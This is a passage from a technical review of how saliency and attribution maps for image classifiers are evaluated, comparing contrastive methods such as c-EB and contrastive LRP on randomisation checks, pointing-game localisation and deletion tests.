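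Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should depend on the weights but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. On three networks, they ran the cascading test, which randomises the weights, and an occlusion test, which replaces the regions each map ranks highest with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the cascading test, but clearly better on the occlusion test.

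One reason for the conflict is that noise lowers SSIM. For two patches with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, the index is

(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) × (2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and non-negative covariances, maps with zero covariance minimise the expected index. Independent random noise has zero covariance. If two noise patches each have a variance of 0.04 and C₂ is 0.0009, the second fraction is only about 0.01, so a map that contains no information gets an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives methods that use them an advantage. In the conference version of the paper, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) warn that anyone who tunes a method on this test may end up selecting a noisier one.

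Contrastive maps are at particular risk of passing these tests without being faithful, because subtraction removes the stable pattern that the classes share. If only rounding errors remain, the map will change unpredictably with the weights or the class and get the best possible score.

Sparsity can have the opposite effect on SSIM. In a patch where both maps are blank, all the means and variances are zero, so both fractions in the SSIM formula, and SSIM itself, equal 1. Two maps that each highlight a different 5% of the patches and are blank elsewhere have an average SSIM of about 0.90. A map that highlights 5% of the patches before randomisation and none after it scores about 0.95. If SSIM is the only measure, a small contrastive map can therefore seem to fail the randomisation test even when everything it highlighted has changed.

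The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make it affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it out both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron receives input from two equally large groups of neurons, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. According to a theorem in the paper, normally distributed random weights then give the weaker group only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one.

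Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their earlier values. The LRP map also stayed largely the same, because most of its relevance passed through the skip connection. A completely different map would have misrepresented the network, because its outputs had not completely changed.

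These are good reasons not to rank methods by SSIM, but they don't account for EB's failure on the random-logit test. That test leaves every weight and activation unchanged, so neither skip connections nor surviving activations can explain why two different classes get the same map. Noise may explain some of the low scores in the other group, but it cannot raise the z-plus rule's score to nearly 1.

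### How the data affect the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images alone can make a method fail a randomisation test. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so trained and untrained networks may both respond to it, and a correct map would highlight the digit for both. The choice of task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the experimenter uses.

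They built tasks in which the relevant part of the image was known in advance. In one task, a shape appeared next to some of the digits. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to recognise the shape, both with 99% accuracy. The maps from guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network and differed visibly from those of an untrained network.

In another task, each image combined two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in a network trained to about 77% accuracy, but highlighted both pictures in an untrained network. The plain gradient also passed, so the revised tests gave no reason to prefer either method. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the necessary condition may be too weak to separate existing methods.

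These experiments do not show that guided backpropagation uses the output layer. Training on a new task also changes the lower layers, and if these respond less to the baboon, even a map that ignores the final classifier can highlight the espresso. Explaining two different classes with the same network can detect that the map ignores the classifier, but comparing a trained network with an untrained one cannot.

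### Repaired versions

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two modified versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, reduces noise by averaging the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of the image before the comparison. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so no learned features remain below the random layers.

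Smoothing made gradient-based methods look considerably worse and barely affected the z-plus rule or guided backpropagation. The largest SSIM gap between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had therefore made the gradient methods look better, as Binder and colleagues predicted, but most of the gap remained after smoothing.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare two maps directly. It sorts a map's scores into the bins of a histogram and computes the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The test score is the relative increase in entropy after randomising the whole network:

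(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

A positive score is good, assuming that a random network should produce a more disordered map. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and data, and none of the maps reached the entropy of pure noise.

This assumption does not suit competitive maps. If 90% of a trained map's scores are in the zero bin and 10% are in one other bin, its entropy is about 0.33. If the map goes blank after randomisation, the entropy falls to zero and the score is −1, the worst possible. Gupta and Arora, judging by eye, counted the same change as a pass.

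Recent papers use both the original test and its repaired versions. *REPEAT* (2024) applied Efficient MPRT to estimates of a map's uncertainty, because the original test takes so much computation. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) combines Efficient MPRT with the random-logit test for satellite and aerial images. The combination is sensible because Efficient MPRT changes only the weights and the random-logit test changes only the class. *P-TAME* (2025) still relies on the original test with SSIM to support a new method.

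*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports rank correlations for randomising layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time. Eleven of the twelve values lie between −0.18 and 0.30, and the paper concludes that the maps depend strongly on the model. The other value, for randomising the fourth layer alone, is 0.92. Either the map or the network made little use of that layer, and checking the network's output would be necessary to tell which.

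### Comparing the two most likely classes

*CASE* tests class sensitivity using the network's two most likely classes, which is a harder and more useful test than using a random logit. The experimenters drew 1,000 images at random for each network and dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each remaining image, they made a map for each of the two classes and calculated the share of the top 5% of pixels that the maps had in common. They then used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median overlap was below 50%.

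The p-values for ImageNet were as follows. A value below 0.05 counts as a pass.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

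The other five methods all belong to the Grad-CAM family. Grad-CAM passed the original weight test but passed this test on only one network, so sensitivity to weights does not guarantee that a map can separate two likely classes.

Success on DenseNet depended on the layer. The original maps came from the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active on average. When the maps came from the normalisation layer just before the classifier, where nearly all channels are active, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed. A pass therefore applies to a particular combination of method, network and layer.

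The test is lenient, since a median overlap of 49% is enough to pass if the sample is large. Two random maps would share only about 5% of their top pixels and pass easily. A small p-value is evidence that the median overlap is below 50%, but it doesn't measure how far below.

CASE also has a built-in advantage because it projects the target's gradient away from the average gradient of its contrast classes, which will often include the second most likely class. If two classes are each other's only contrast class and their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their projected gradients have a similarity of −0.9. The main experiments averaged three contrast classes, which weakens the effect, but low overlap is still partly a consequence of the formula. The projection could also have caused a problem by removing almost the entire gradient, but this did not happen in any of 4,774 maps.

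*CASE* therefore also reports how far the network's confidence fell after removing the top 5% of pixels. CASE's average drop was 0.205 on ConvNeXt, 0.116 on DenseNet, 0.141 on ResNet and 0.132 on VGG. Grad-CAM's drops, in the same order, were 0.192, 0.113, 0.136 and 0.133, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On VGG, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) did significantly better than CASE. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ as significantly better, but its table gives that method a smaller drop than CASE, 0.102. The contrast thus made the maps more specific to a class without measurably changing their fidelity relative to Grad-CAM. The comparison did not include contrastive LRP or c-EB.

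### What a pass or a failure means for a sparse contrastive map

Before concluding that a method has failed, a practitioner should check that the network's output changed, that blank patches have not inflated the similarity, and that the comparison kept the signs of the scores. For a class test, they should also check that the two classes rest on different evidence. If these checks pass and the map still stays the same, it cannot explain why the network chose one class over another. It may still be useful for other purposes. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features can be enough to predict the illness and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

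Passing a randomisation test shows only that the map is not completely independent of the weights or the class. A further check is to take the signed map before truncation and rescaling and record its total absolute score as a share of the relevance that the method propagated. A tiny share suggests that rescaling has magnified a small remainder, and repeating the calculation at higher numerical precision will show whether that remainder is just rounding error. If the map passes because it goes blank, a map for the second most likely class is a better test, since the network still has evidence for that class. Even a stable map that differs between the two classes may highlight pixels that hardly affect the output, and no randomisation test can detect this.

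## Localisation experiments: does the map fall on the right object?

Contrastive maps do very well in localisation tests that require marking one point on the named object, but much worse in tests that require covering the whole object.

### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues devised the pointing game to measure how well a map singles out one object in a crowded photograph. The experimenter names a category that appears in the picture, such as "bicycle", and finds the highest point of the map for that category. The point counts as a hit if it falls on any bicycle and a miss otherwise. The final score is the fraction of hits in each category, averaged over all categories. Because the experimenter supplies the correct label, the score doesn't depend on whether the network would have chosen it.

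The experiment used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC07, which come with boxes around the objects, and 40,137 from MS COCO, which come with exact outlines of objects in 80 categories. Zhang and colleagues took three networks trained on ImageNet (CNN-S, VGG16 and GoogleNet) and retrained only their output layers for the new categories.

The maps from class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, were only 7 pixels across on their shorter side. To make the comparison fairer to such coarse maps, Zhang and colleagues extended every object by a margin of 15 pixels, in images whose shorter side was 224 pixels. The margin helps most with small objects. For example, a square of 20 by 20 pixels grows to 50 by 50, more than six times the area.

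Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5% on VOC07, because one large object often dominates the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results for a difficult subset, in which the named category covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The accuracies for GoogleNet, in per cent, were:

| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
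|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| EB | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| c-EB | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

EB did no better than the plain gradient on VOC07 and only slightly better on COCO, so most of the improvement came from the contrast. On the difficult subsets, c-EB beat EB by 9 to 12 percentage points with all three networks. It was the best method for 69 of the 80 COCO categories, and did especially well on small objects such as remote controls, ties and baseball bats.

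The improvement depends on normalising at every neuron. On the difficult VOC07 subset, c-EB's accuracy was only 58.1% with normalisation just before the subtraction, and 41.6% without any normalisation, slightly worse than pointing at the centre.

Subtracting the map for a negated class also helped deconvolution, an older method that discards negative signals at each ReLU. Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 67.7%. CAM, which keeps negative evidence, stayed at 61.9%. Both results fit the earlier analysis, in which subtracting the negated map helps only methods that discard negative evidence.

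### Covering the whole object

The order of EB and c-EB reverses when the task is to draw a box around the main object in an ImageNet photograph. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold at a multiple of the map's average score and drew the tightest box around everything above it. They used separate images to choose the best multiple for each method. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. EB had an error rate of 38.7%, compared with 41.6% for the gradient and 57.0% for c-EB.

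Zhang and colleagues explain that c-EB usually highlights only the most discriminative part of an object. If a dog fills a 100-by-100-pixel box and the map covers only its 50-by-60-pixel head, the overlap is 30% and the predicted box counts as wrong. The same map would score a hit in the pointing game. The best threshold for c-EB was zero, which keeps every positive score, so a lower threshold could not have recovered the rest of the object. The 18-percentage-point difference is the clearest measured drawback of the extra sparsity.

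On a third task, matching phrases to regions of a photograph, the results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on about 18,000 image tags and used its maps to rank candidate regions for phrases in the Flickr30k Entities dataset. The top-ranked region was correct for 28.5% of phrases with EB and 26.2% with c-EB. For objects that covered less than a quarter of the image, it was correct for 15.0% with EB and 21.2% with c-EB.

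When success required only one correct region among the top five, EB did better than c-EB only for people (68.6% against 63.5%). c-EB did better for the other seven types of phrase, including clothing (47.6% against 37.7%), body parts (24.5% against 16.1%) and scenes. Scenes are usually large, so size alone does not determine which method works better.

### Testing more than the highest point

The pointing game scores a map only by its highest point, so a map can count as a hit even if most of it lies on the background or it covers little of the object. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) reports very high pointing accuracy for a method whose maps contain very few positive pixels.

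Gu and colleagues made the pointing game harder. They keep the highest-scoring pixels that together account for a chosen percentage of the map's total score, and count a hit only if all of those pixels lie inside the object's box. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, both versions of contrastive LRP were much more accurate than ordinary LRP at every percentage, with AlexNet and with VGG16. Guided backpropagation did better than contrastive LRP on VGG16 when only the highest-scoring pixels were kept.

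Iwana and colleagues also report accuracy at different levels of energy, but they define energy as the percentage of positive pixels that remain, whatever their scores. In their formula, each pixel counts separately, so accuracy is the share of remaining pixels inside the box. The percentages in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

Both definitions can favour sparse maps, in different ways. Suppose a map has three positive pixels with scores of 6, 3 and 1, and only the pixel with a score of 3 lies outside the box. It takes the first two pixels to reach 75% of the summed score, so the map misses in Gu and colleagues' game. Squaring the scores gives 36, 9 and 1, so the first pixel alone makes up 78% of the total and the map scores a hit.

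Squaring has no effect in the other game, because it changes neither the order nor the number of positive pixels. Subtracting 3 from every score and setting negative values to zero leaves only the first pixel positive, which raises the accuracy with all positive pixels included from 67% to 100%. Neither change uses any information from the network, so part of a contrastive map's advantage in these games may come from truncation alone.

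Softmax-gradient LRP, which weights rival classes by their probability, was the most accurate of the LRP methods that Iwana and colleagues tested on VGG16. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation, was more accurate than Softmax-gradient LRP below 67% energy and less accurate above it. Random maps scored close to zero at every energy level, which is hard to reconcile with the published formula. The probability that a random pixel falls inside a box should equal the box's share of the image area, which is often large in ImageNet. Scores near zero would make more sense if the experiment had required every remaining pixel to lie inside the box, as Gu and colleagues did.

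### Ties and coarse maps

The result of a pointing game also depends on how finely a map divides the image. *Playing the Network Backward* examines this problem on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. The Quantus software counts a hit if any pixel tied for the highest score lies on the object. A pixel-level map usually has one top-scoring pixel, while a map that scores whole patches can have hundreds or thousands. Choosing one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches.

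The paper then averaged every map over the same grid of 16-by-16-pixel cells, which brought the leading methods' scores closer together. AttnLRP and LRP with the gamma rule led on a vision transformer. On ResNet-50, LRP with the gamma rule shared the lead with Grad-CAM and LayerCAM. A ranking that mixes coarse and fine maps may therefore reflect the maps' resolution as much as how the methods assign relevance.

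Binary maps, such as those of Selective Tuning, have no single highest point. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) deals with this by summing binary masks of several sizes and blurring the result. The score then applies to the blurred map, which is less sparse than any of the masks.

### Pointing at the same object for every class

A method can score well on the pointing game without distinguishing between classes. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, a method that points at the dog whichever class it explains will be right half of the time. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) proposes a restricted pointing game that exposes this behaviour. It makes one map, for the class with the highest output, and compares it with every object in the image.

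The method that always points at the dog scores 50% in both games. A method that locates each animal correctly scores 100% in the original game but only 50% in the restricted one, because its map for "dog" misses the cat. A large drop is therefore a good sign. Khakzar and colleagues used VGG16 and VOC07 photographs with several categories, and obtained these results:

| Method | Original game (%) | Restricted game (%) | Correlation between classes |
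|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.1 | 48.9 | 0.03 |
| Gradient | 52.7 | 45.1 | 0.44 |
| Signed LRP | 51.1 | 44.2 | 0.59 |
| Positive-only LRP | 50.6 | 50.0 | 0.99 |

The test in the last column, from *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020), compares the maps for the classes with the highest and lowest outputs. Positive-only LRP, which uses the same rule as EB, had nearly identical maps for the two classes, though its score barely fell in the restricted game. The maps marked a prominent object regardless of class, which agrees with the randomisation results for the same rule.

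Khakzar and colleagues did not test c-EB or contrastive LRP. Images in the difficult subsets always contain a second category, so the large improvement from EB to c-EB on those subsets suggests that the contrast does move the map's highest point from one object to another.

### When the evidence lies outside the object

The main objection to all these tests is that a network may rely on the background. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) cites networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and others that labelled an empty green landscape a "herd of sheep". A faithful map of the second error would highlight the landscape, but it could not score a hit because the image contains no sheep.

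The pointing game has the same problem when the label is correct. Zhang and colleagues describe a photograph in which the map for "sink" fell on the faucet, and another in which ski poles and skis were confused. They attribute both failures to objects that often appear together. If the network had learned to recognise sinks partly by their faucets, the map correctly showed what the network used, but the game still counted it as a miss.

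An unfaithful map can also score a hit. Always pointing at the image centre doesn't use the network, yet it succeeds on more than two thirds of the VOC07 test set. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) therefore treats the pointing game as a measure of plausibility and reports deletion scores alongside it.

This objection is weaker for comparisons between two methods on the same network. If the c-EB map falls on the remote control and the EB map falls on the sofa, the network must contain some information about where the remote control is, since neither method receives its position. But the comparison doesn't show how much the network relied on that information when it computed the logit.

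### Image grids and disconnected inputs

Image grids give the experimenter more control over where the evidence lies. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, combined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid. Each photograph came from a set that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The score for a class is

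L = positive relevance in its own photograph / positive relevance in the whole grid.

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads relevance evenly scores 0.25. The grid includes each photograph's background, so a map can highlight the water around a boat without lowering its score.

Rao and colleagues tested LRP with the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers and a signed rule in the fully connected ones. It localised well at every depth of VGG19 and ResNet-152, and was the best method overall. Maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were close to random at the pixel level but localised about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Blurring the pixel-level maps from VGG19 with a Gaussian filter made them less sparse and much better at locating the right photograph.

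LRP's high score depends on suppressing negative relevance. When Rao and colleagues used the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, values of γ up to 0.01 gave poor maps at the pixel level, while larger values worked well. They explain that a positive-only rule preserves the signs that the signed rule produced near the output, where localisation is already good. The score is therefore little evidence that the map reflects the computation in the convolutional layers. The result also doesn't apply to EB, which has no signed layers at the top.

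Even in a grid, one photograph can contain evidence for another's class. Two breeds of dog share features, for example, so relevance on the wrong dog may be faithful. Rao and colleagues ruled this out in a second test by processing each photograph separately and giving each its own classifier, so the other photographs could not affect the explained logit. They also placed the same class in two opposite corners of the grid to catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

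Grad-CAM highlighted both corners, although only one could influence the output. LRP and the gradient-based methods were almost perfect, because no signal travels back through a connection with zero weight. EB should pass for the same reason. Rao and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, since it does not measure how a map distributes relevance within the correct photograph.

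Rao and colleagues also built a network for which the z-plus rule fails. They gave a neuron two extra inputs, which carry the summed activations of the disconnected photographs with opposite signs. These cancel, so adding them doesn't change the network's output for any image. If the neuron receives 2 units from the correct photograph and 98 and −98 from the extra inputs, the z-plus rule ignores the −98 and sends 98% of the relevance to photographs that have no influence. A signed rule would send those photographs equal positive and negative amounts, which cancel.

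The same construction works for EB, which requires non-negative activations, if both added neurons have an activation of 98 and weights of 1 and −1. This proves that a positive-only map can localise almost perfectly in one network and fail completely in another that computes the same function. The example is artificial, but ordinary networks also contain positive and negative contributions that partly cancel.

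### Synthetic scenes

Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes to control the evidence. Each of their 10,000 images shows 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the map should fall on that sphere. The benchmark has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 that are more complex and may involve comparing or counting objects.

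They measured two things. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total relevance that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the object has and reports what share of them lie on it. For the simple questions that the network answered correctly, the averages were:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EB | 0.80 | 0.69 |
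| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The LRP version in the table differs from EB only at the input layer, where it uses a rule designed for pixel values. EB placed 90% of its relevance on objects of some kind, so about half of the relevance that missed the target fell on other objects and the rest on the background. To check that the target contained the evidence, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. For other questions, the network might also use an object's shadow, which the masks leave out. EB's scores were slightly higher on the colour questions, at 0.82 and 0.71.

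These results are compatible with the finding that positive-only maps are insensitive to the class. The question changes the network's activations before any relevance propagates back, so a map can highlight the right object while remaining almost independent of the answer. The benchmark therefore supports using EB to find which object the network attended to, but offers much weaker support for using it to explain why the network answered "metal" and not "rubber".

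The way Arras and colleagues prepared the maps also affects the scores. They tried ten ways of combining the three colour channels and reported the best one for each method. For mass accuracy, the best choices squared the relevance values. If a map puts 0.75 of its relevance on one pixel inside the target and 0.25 on one pixel outside it, squaring raises its mass accuracy from 0.75 to 0.90 but leaves its rank accuracy unchanged.

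Arras and colleagues did not include contrastive variants, and mass accuracy and rank accuracy would probably give them very different scores. For example, if an object covers 1,000 pixels and a truncated map has 200 positive pixels, all on the object, its mass accuracy is 1. Its rank accuracy could be as low as 0.2, because the other 800 places in the top 1,000 go to pixels tied at zero, which may all lie outside the object.

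## Deletion experiments: does removing the highlighted input change the output?

A deletion test removes the parts of the input that a map ranks highest and measures how the network's output changes. Unlike a localisation test, it doesn't use outlines drawn by people. A map that highlights the water around a boat can therefore score well if the network relied on the water. The result also depends on which output the experimenter measures, how much of the input they remove and what they put in its place.

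### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018) proposed the two standard curves, deletion and insertion. For deletion, the experimenter removes pixels in order from highest to lowest score and records the probability of the explained class after each step. If the map is good, the probability falls sharply and the area under the curve is small. For insertion, the experimenter starts with an empty image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a good map produces a fast rise and a large area. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows* (2026) uses a typical current version, which takes 100 steps and replaces missing pixels with the dataset's average colour.

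Tests on text often use two single measurements instead. Sarpong and Commey define comprehensiveness as the drop in the prediction after removing the top-ranked features, and sufficiency as the drop after removing everything else.

Deletion tends to favour sharp maps, while insertion tends to favour spread-out ones. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion starts from the original image, so its first steps test the network on images close to the real one, whereas insertion starts from a black image, to which spread-out maps add more secondary information. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that insertion ranked methods differently from deletion and tended to favour broader maps. A small contrastive map is therefore likely to look better on a deletion curve than on an insertion curve, whether or not it is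 faithful.

### Which output to watch

The three-input network shows how much the choice of output matters. Setting one input at a time to zero, and leaving out the improbable class C, gives these results:

| Removed input | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 0.73 | A |
| x₁ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | A |
| x₂ | 2 | 2.5 | 0.38 | B |
| x₃ | 3.5 | 1 | 0.92 | A |

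Removing x₁ lowers A's logit by 1.5, more than removing any other input, but it lowers B's logit by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Removing x₂ lowers A's logit by only 1 but changes the prediction to B. EB ranks x₁ first, so it scores better on a test that measures A's logit. c-EB ranks x₂ first, so it scores better on a test that measures A's probability or counts changed predictions. Both results are correct because the two maps explain different quantities.

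Neither test reveals the evidence against A that truncation hides. Removing x₃ widens A's lead by 1.5, but an experimenter who removes only the highlighted input will not see this effect.

A test that uses the sizes of the scores can detect the omission. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows* includes one called faithfulness correlation, which removes 100 random subsets, each with about 5% of the features, and correlates the subsets' total scores with the resulting drops in the prediction. In the three-input network, removing the inputs one at a time lowers A's lead by 0, 1.5 and −1.5. The correlation between the c-EB scores and these drops is 1 before truncation and 0.87 after.

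The choice of output can also give one method a built-in advantage. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text's tokens at a time and records how often the predicted label flips. It notes that Value Zeroing should in theory be unbeatable if the test measures changes in probability, because the method scores features by how much zeroing them changes the probability. Counting flips weakens this advantage, since a large change in probability need not change the label.

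### A probability-based method on a probability-based test

The main deletion evidence for weighted contrast, the method of Wang and Wang, has a similar problem. Eriksson and colleagues repeated their experiment with a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 200 kinds of bird. They kept only the parts of each photograph with positive scores, or only those with negative scores, and blurred the rest. They then measured the explained class's probability relative to the two leading classes. For the most likely class, with logit y₁, this is

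exp(y₁) / (exp(y₁) + exp(y₂)),

where y₂ is the logit of the second most likely class. They used only photographs in which the second class had a probability above 0.1, and changed the same number of pixels for both methods. For Grad-CAM, the averages were:

| Explained class | Full image | Positive parts, ordinary map | Positive parts, weighted contrast | Negative parts, ordinary map | Negative parts, weighted contrast |
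|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second most likely | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Weighted contrast did better in every comparison. Keeping only the parts it marked as evidence for the second class made that class the clear top prediction. Using zeros or the average colour instead of blur changed the results for weighted contrast by less than 0.03.

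Eriksson and colleagues find this outcome unsurprising, like the result of Wang and Wang's experiment with tiny pixel changes, because both the method and the test use the probability. The overlap is even closer here, since the relative probability depends only on the difference between the two leading logits, and weighted contrast explains almost exactly that difference when two classes dominate. The experiment is good evidence that the contrast finds what separates the two birds, but it doesn't show that the ordinary map misrepresents the logit.

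The advantage also depends on the second class having a substantial probability. In photographs where that probability was below 0.1, keeping the positive parts gave 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with weighted contrast. The results for the negative parts still differed, at 0.442 and 0.351 respectively.

### Removing a single patch

Gu and colleagues tested contrastive LRP by removing one small patch from each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They made a map for the correct class, found its highest point and replaced the 9-by-9-pixel patch around it with the dataset's average values at that position. They then recorded how far the activation of the class's output neuron fell. The average drops were:

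| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated class | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The contrast increased LRP's drop by 25–29% on AlexNet but only by about 4–5% on VGG16. Guided backpropagation did best on VGG16, although its maps barely change when the output layer is random. A method can therefore find a spot that strongly affects the output without using the part of the network that distinguishes the classes. This is possible because most ImageNet photographs have one dominant object, and damaging its most conspicuous part usually lowers the correct class's score. The test also examines only the map's highest point, so it provides no evidence about the rest.

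Iwana and colleagues recognised that a method may do well on such a test just by finding the most conspicuous object. They first repeated the test on VGG16 with patches from 1 to 9 pixels wide, this time measuring the softmax probability. Removing the patches highlighted by Softmax-gradient LRP lowered the correct class's probability more than removing those highlighted by ordinary or contrastive LRP at every size, although Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better with patches of 5 pixels or more.

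Iwana and colleagues then explained the second most probable class, which is often a less prominent object. Softmax-gradient LRP now did best at every patch size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind contrastive LRP. Removing the patch that ordinary LRP ranked highest raised the second class's probability, as did removing a random patch. They infer that these patches lay on the main object, so removing them lowered the leading class's probability and raised the second's.

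This test gives better evidence for contrastive methods than the first one did, because a map that always highlights the main object fails this test. Softmax-gradient LRP does have an advantage, since it starts from the probability that the test measures. Contrastive LRP starts from the logit and lacks this advantage, but it also beat ordinary LRP.

Gu and colleagues ran a similar check on the eight hidden neurons they had explained for the "toyshop" picture. For each neuron, they removed the patch that contrastive LRP ranked highest and measured the activations of all eight. The explained neuron's activation fell considerably, often more than any other neuron's. Testing whether the evidence is specific to one output requires comparing the effects of removal on several outputs.

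### How much to remove

The ranking of methods can depend on how much of the input is removed. In the three-input network, EB ranks x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃. Removing x₁ leaves the probability of A at 0.73, and removing x₂ as well lowers it to 0.38. Removing all three returns it to 0.73, because A's bias gives it a lead of 1 even when all inputs are zero. c-EB ranks x₂ first, so removing its top-ranked input lowers the probability to 0.38 immediately. After two removals, c-EB can do no better than EB.

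The rest of the c-EB curve depends on how the software breaks ties, since x₁ and x₃ both have a score of zero. If it removes x₁ next, the average height of the curve is 0.50, which is better than EB's 0.61. If it removes x₃ next, the probability returns to 0.73 and the average is also 0.61. In a truncated map of a photograph, most pixels may be tied at zero, so much of the curve may reflect an arbitrary order. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows*, for example, removes tied pixels row by row. Ranking the inputs by their signed scores from before truncation avoids these ties, because x₁ then comes before x₃.

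The area under the curve also depends on the network's confidence, which matters when comparing networks. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared vision transformers before and after removing many of their weights. The pruned networks had smaller deletion areas, which normally indicate better maps, but they also lost confidence when pixels were removed in random order. Zhang therefore compared each map with a random removal order on the same image.

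### What replaces the removed part

Removing an input means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value can reverse the result. In the three-input network, setting x₂ to zero changes the prediction to B, which suggests that x₂ was evidence for A. But if the dataset's average for x₂ were 1.5, using that average instead would increase A's lead from 1 to 1.75, which would suggest that x₂ was evidence against A.

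A more general objection is that removal creates inputs unlike anything the network saw in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

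This objection applies most to large removals. A 9-by-9 patch is only 0.16% of a 224-by-224 image, and random patches of that size had little effect in Gu and colleagues' experiment. But even a small patch can add artificial edges, so a random patch is a useful control.

### Retraining the network: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It works as follows:

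1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the changed images, five for each combination of method and percentage.
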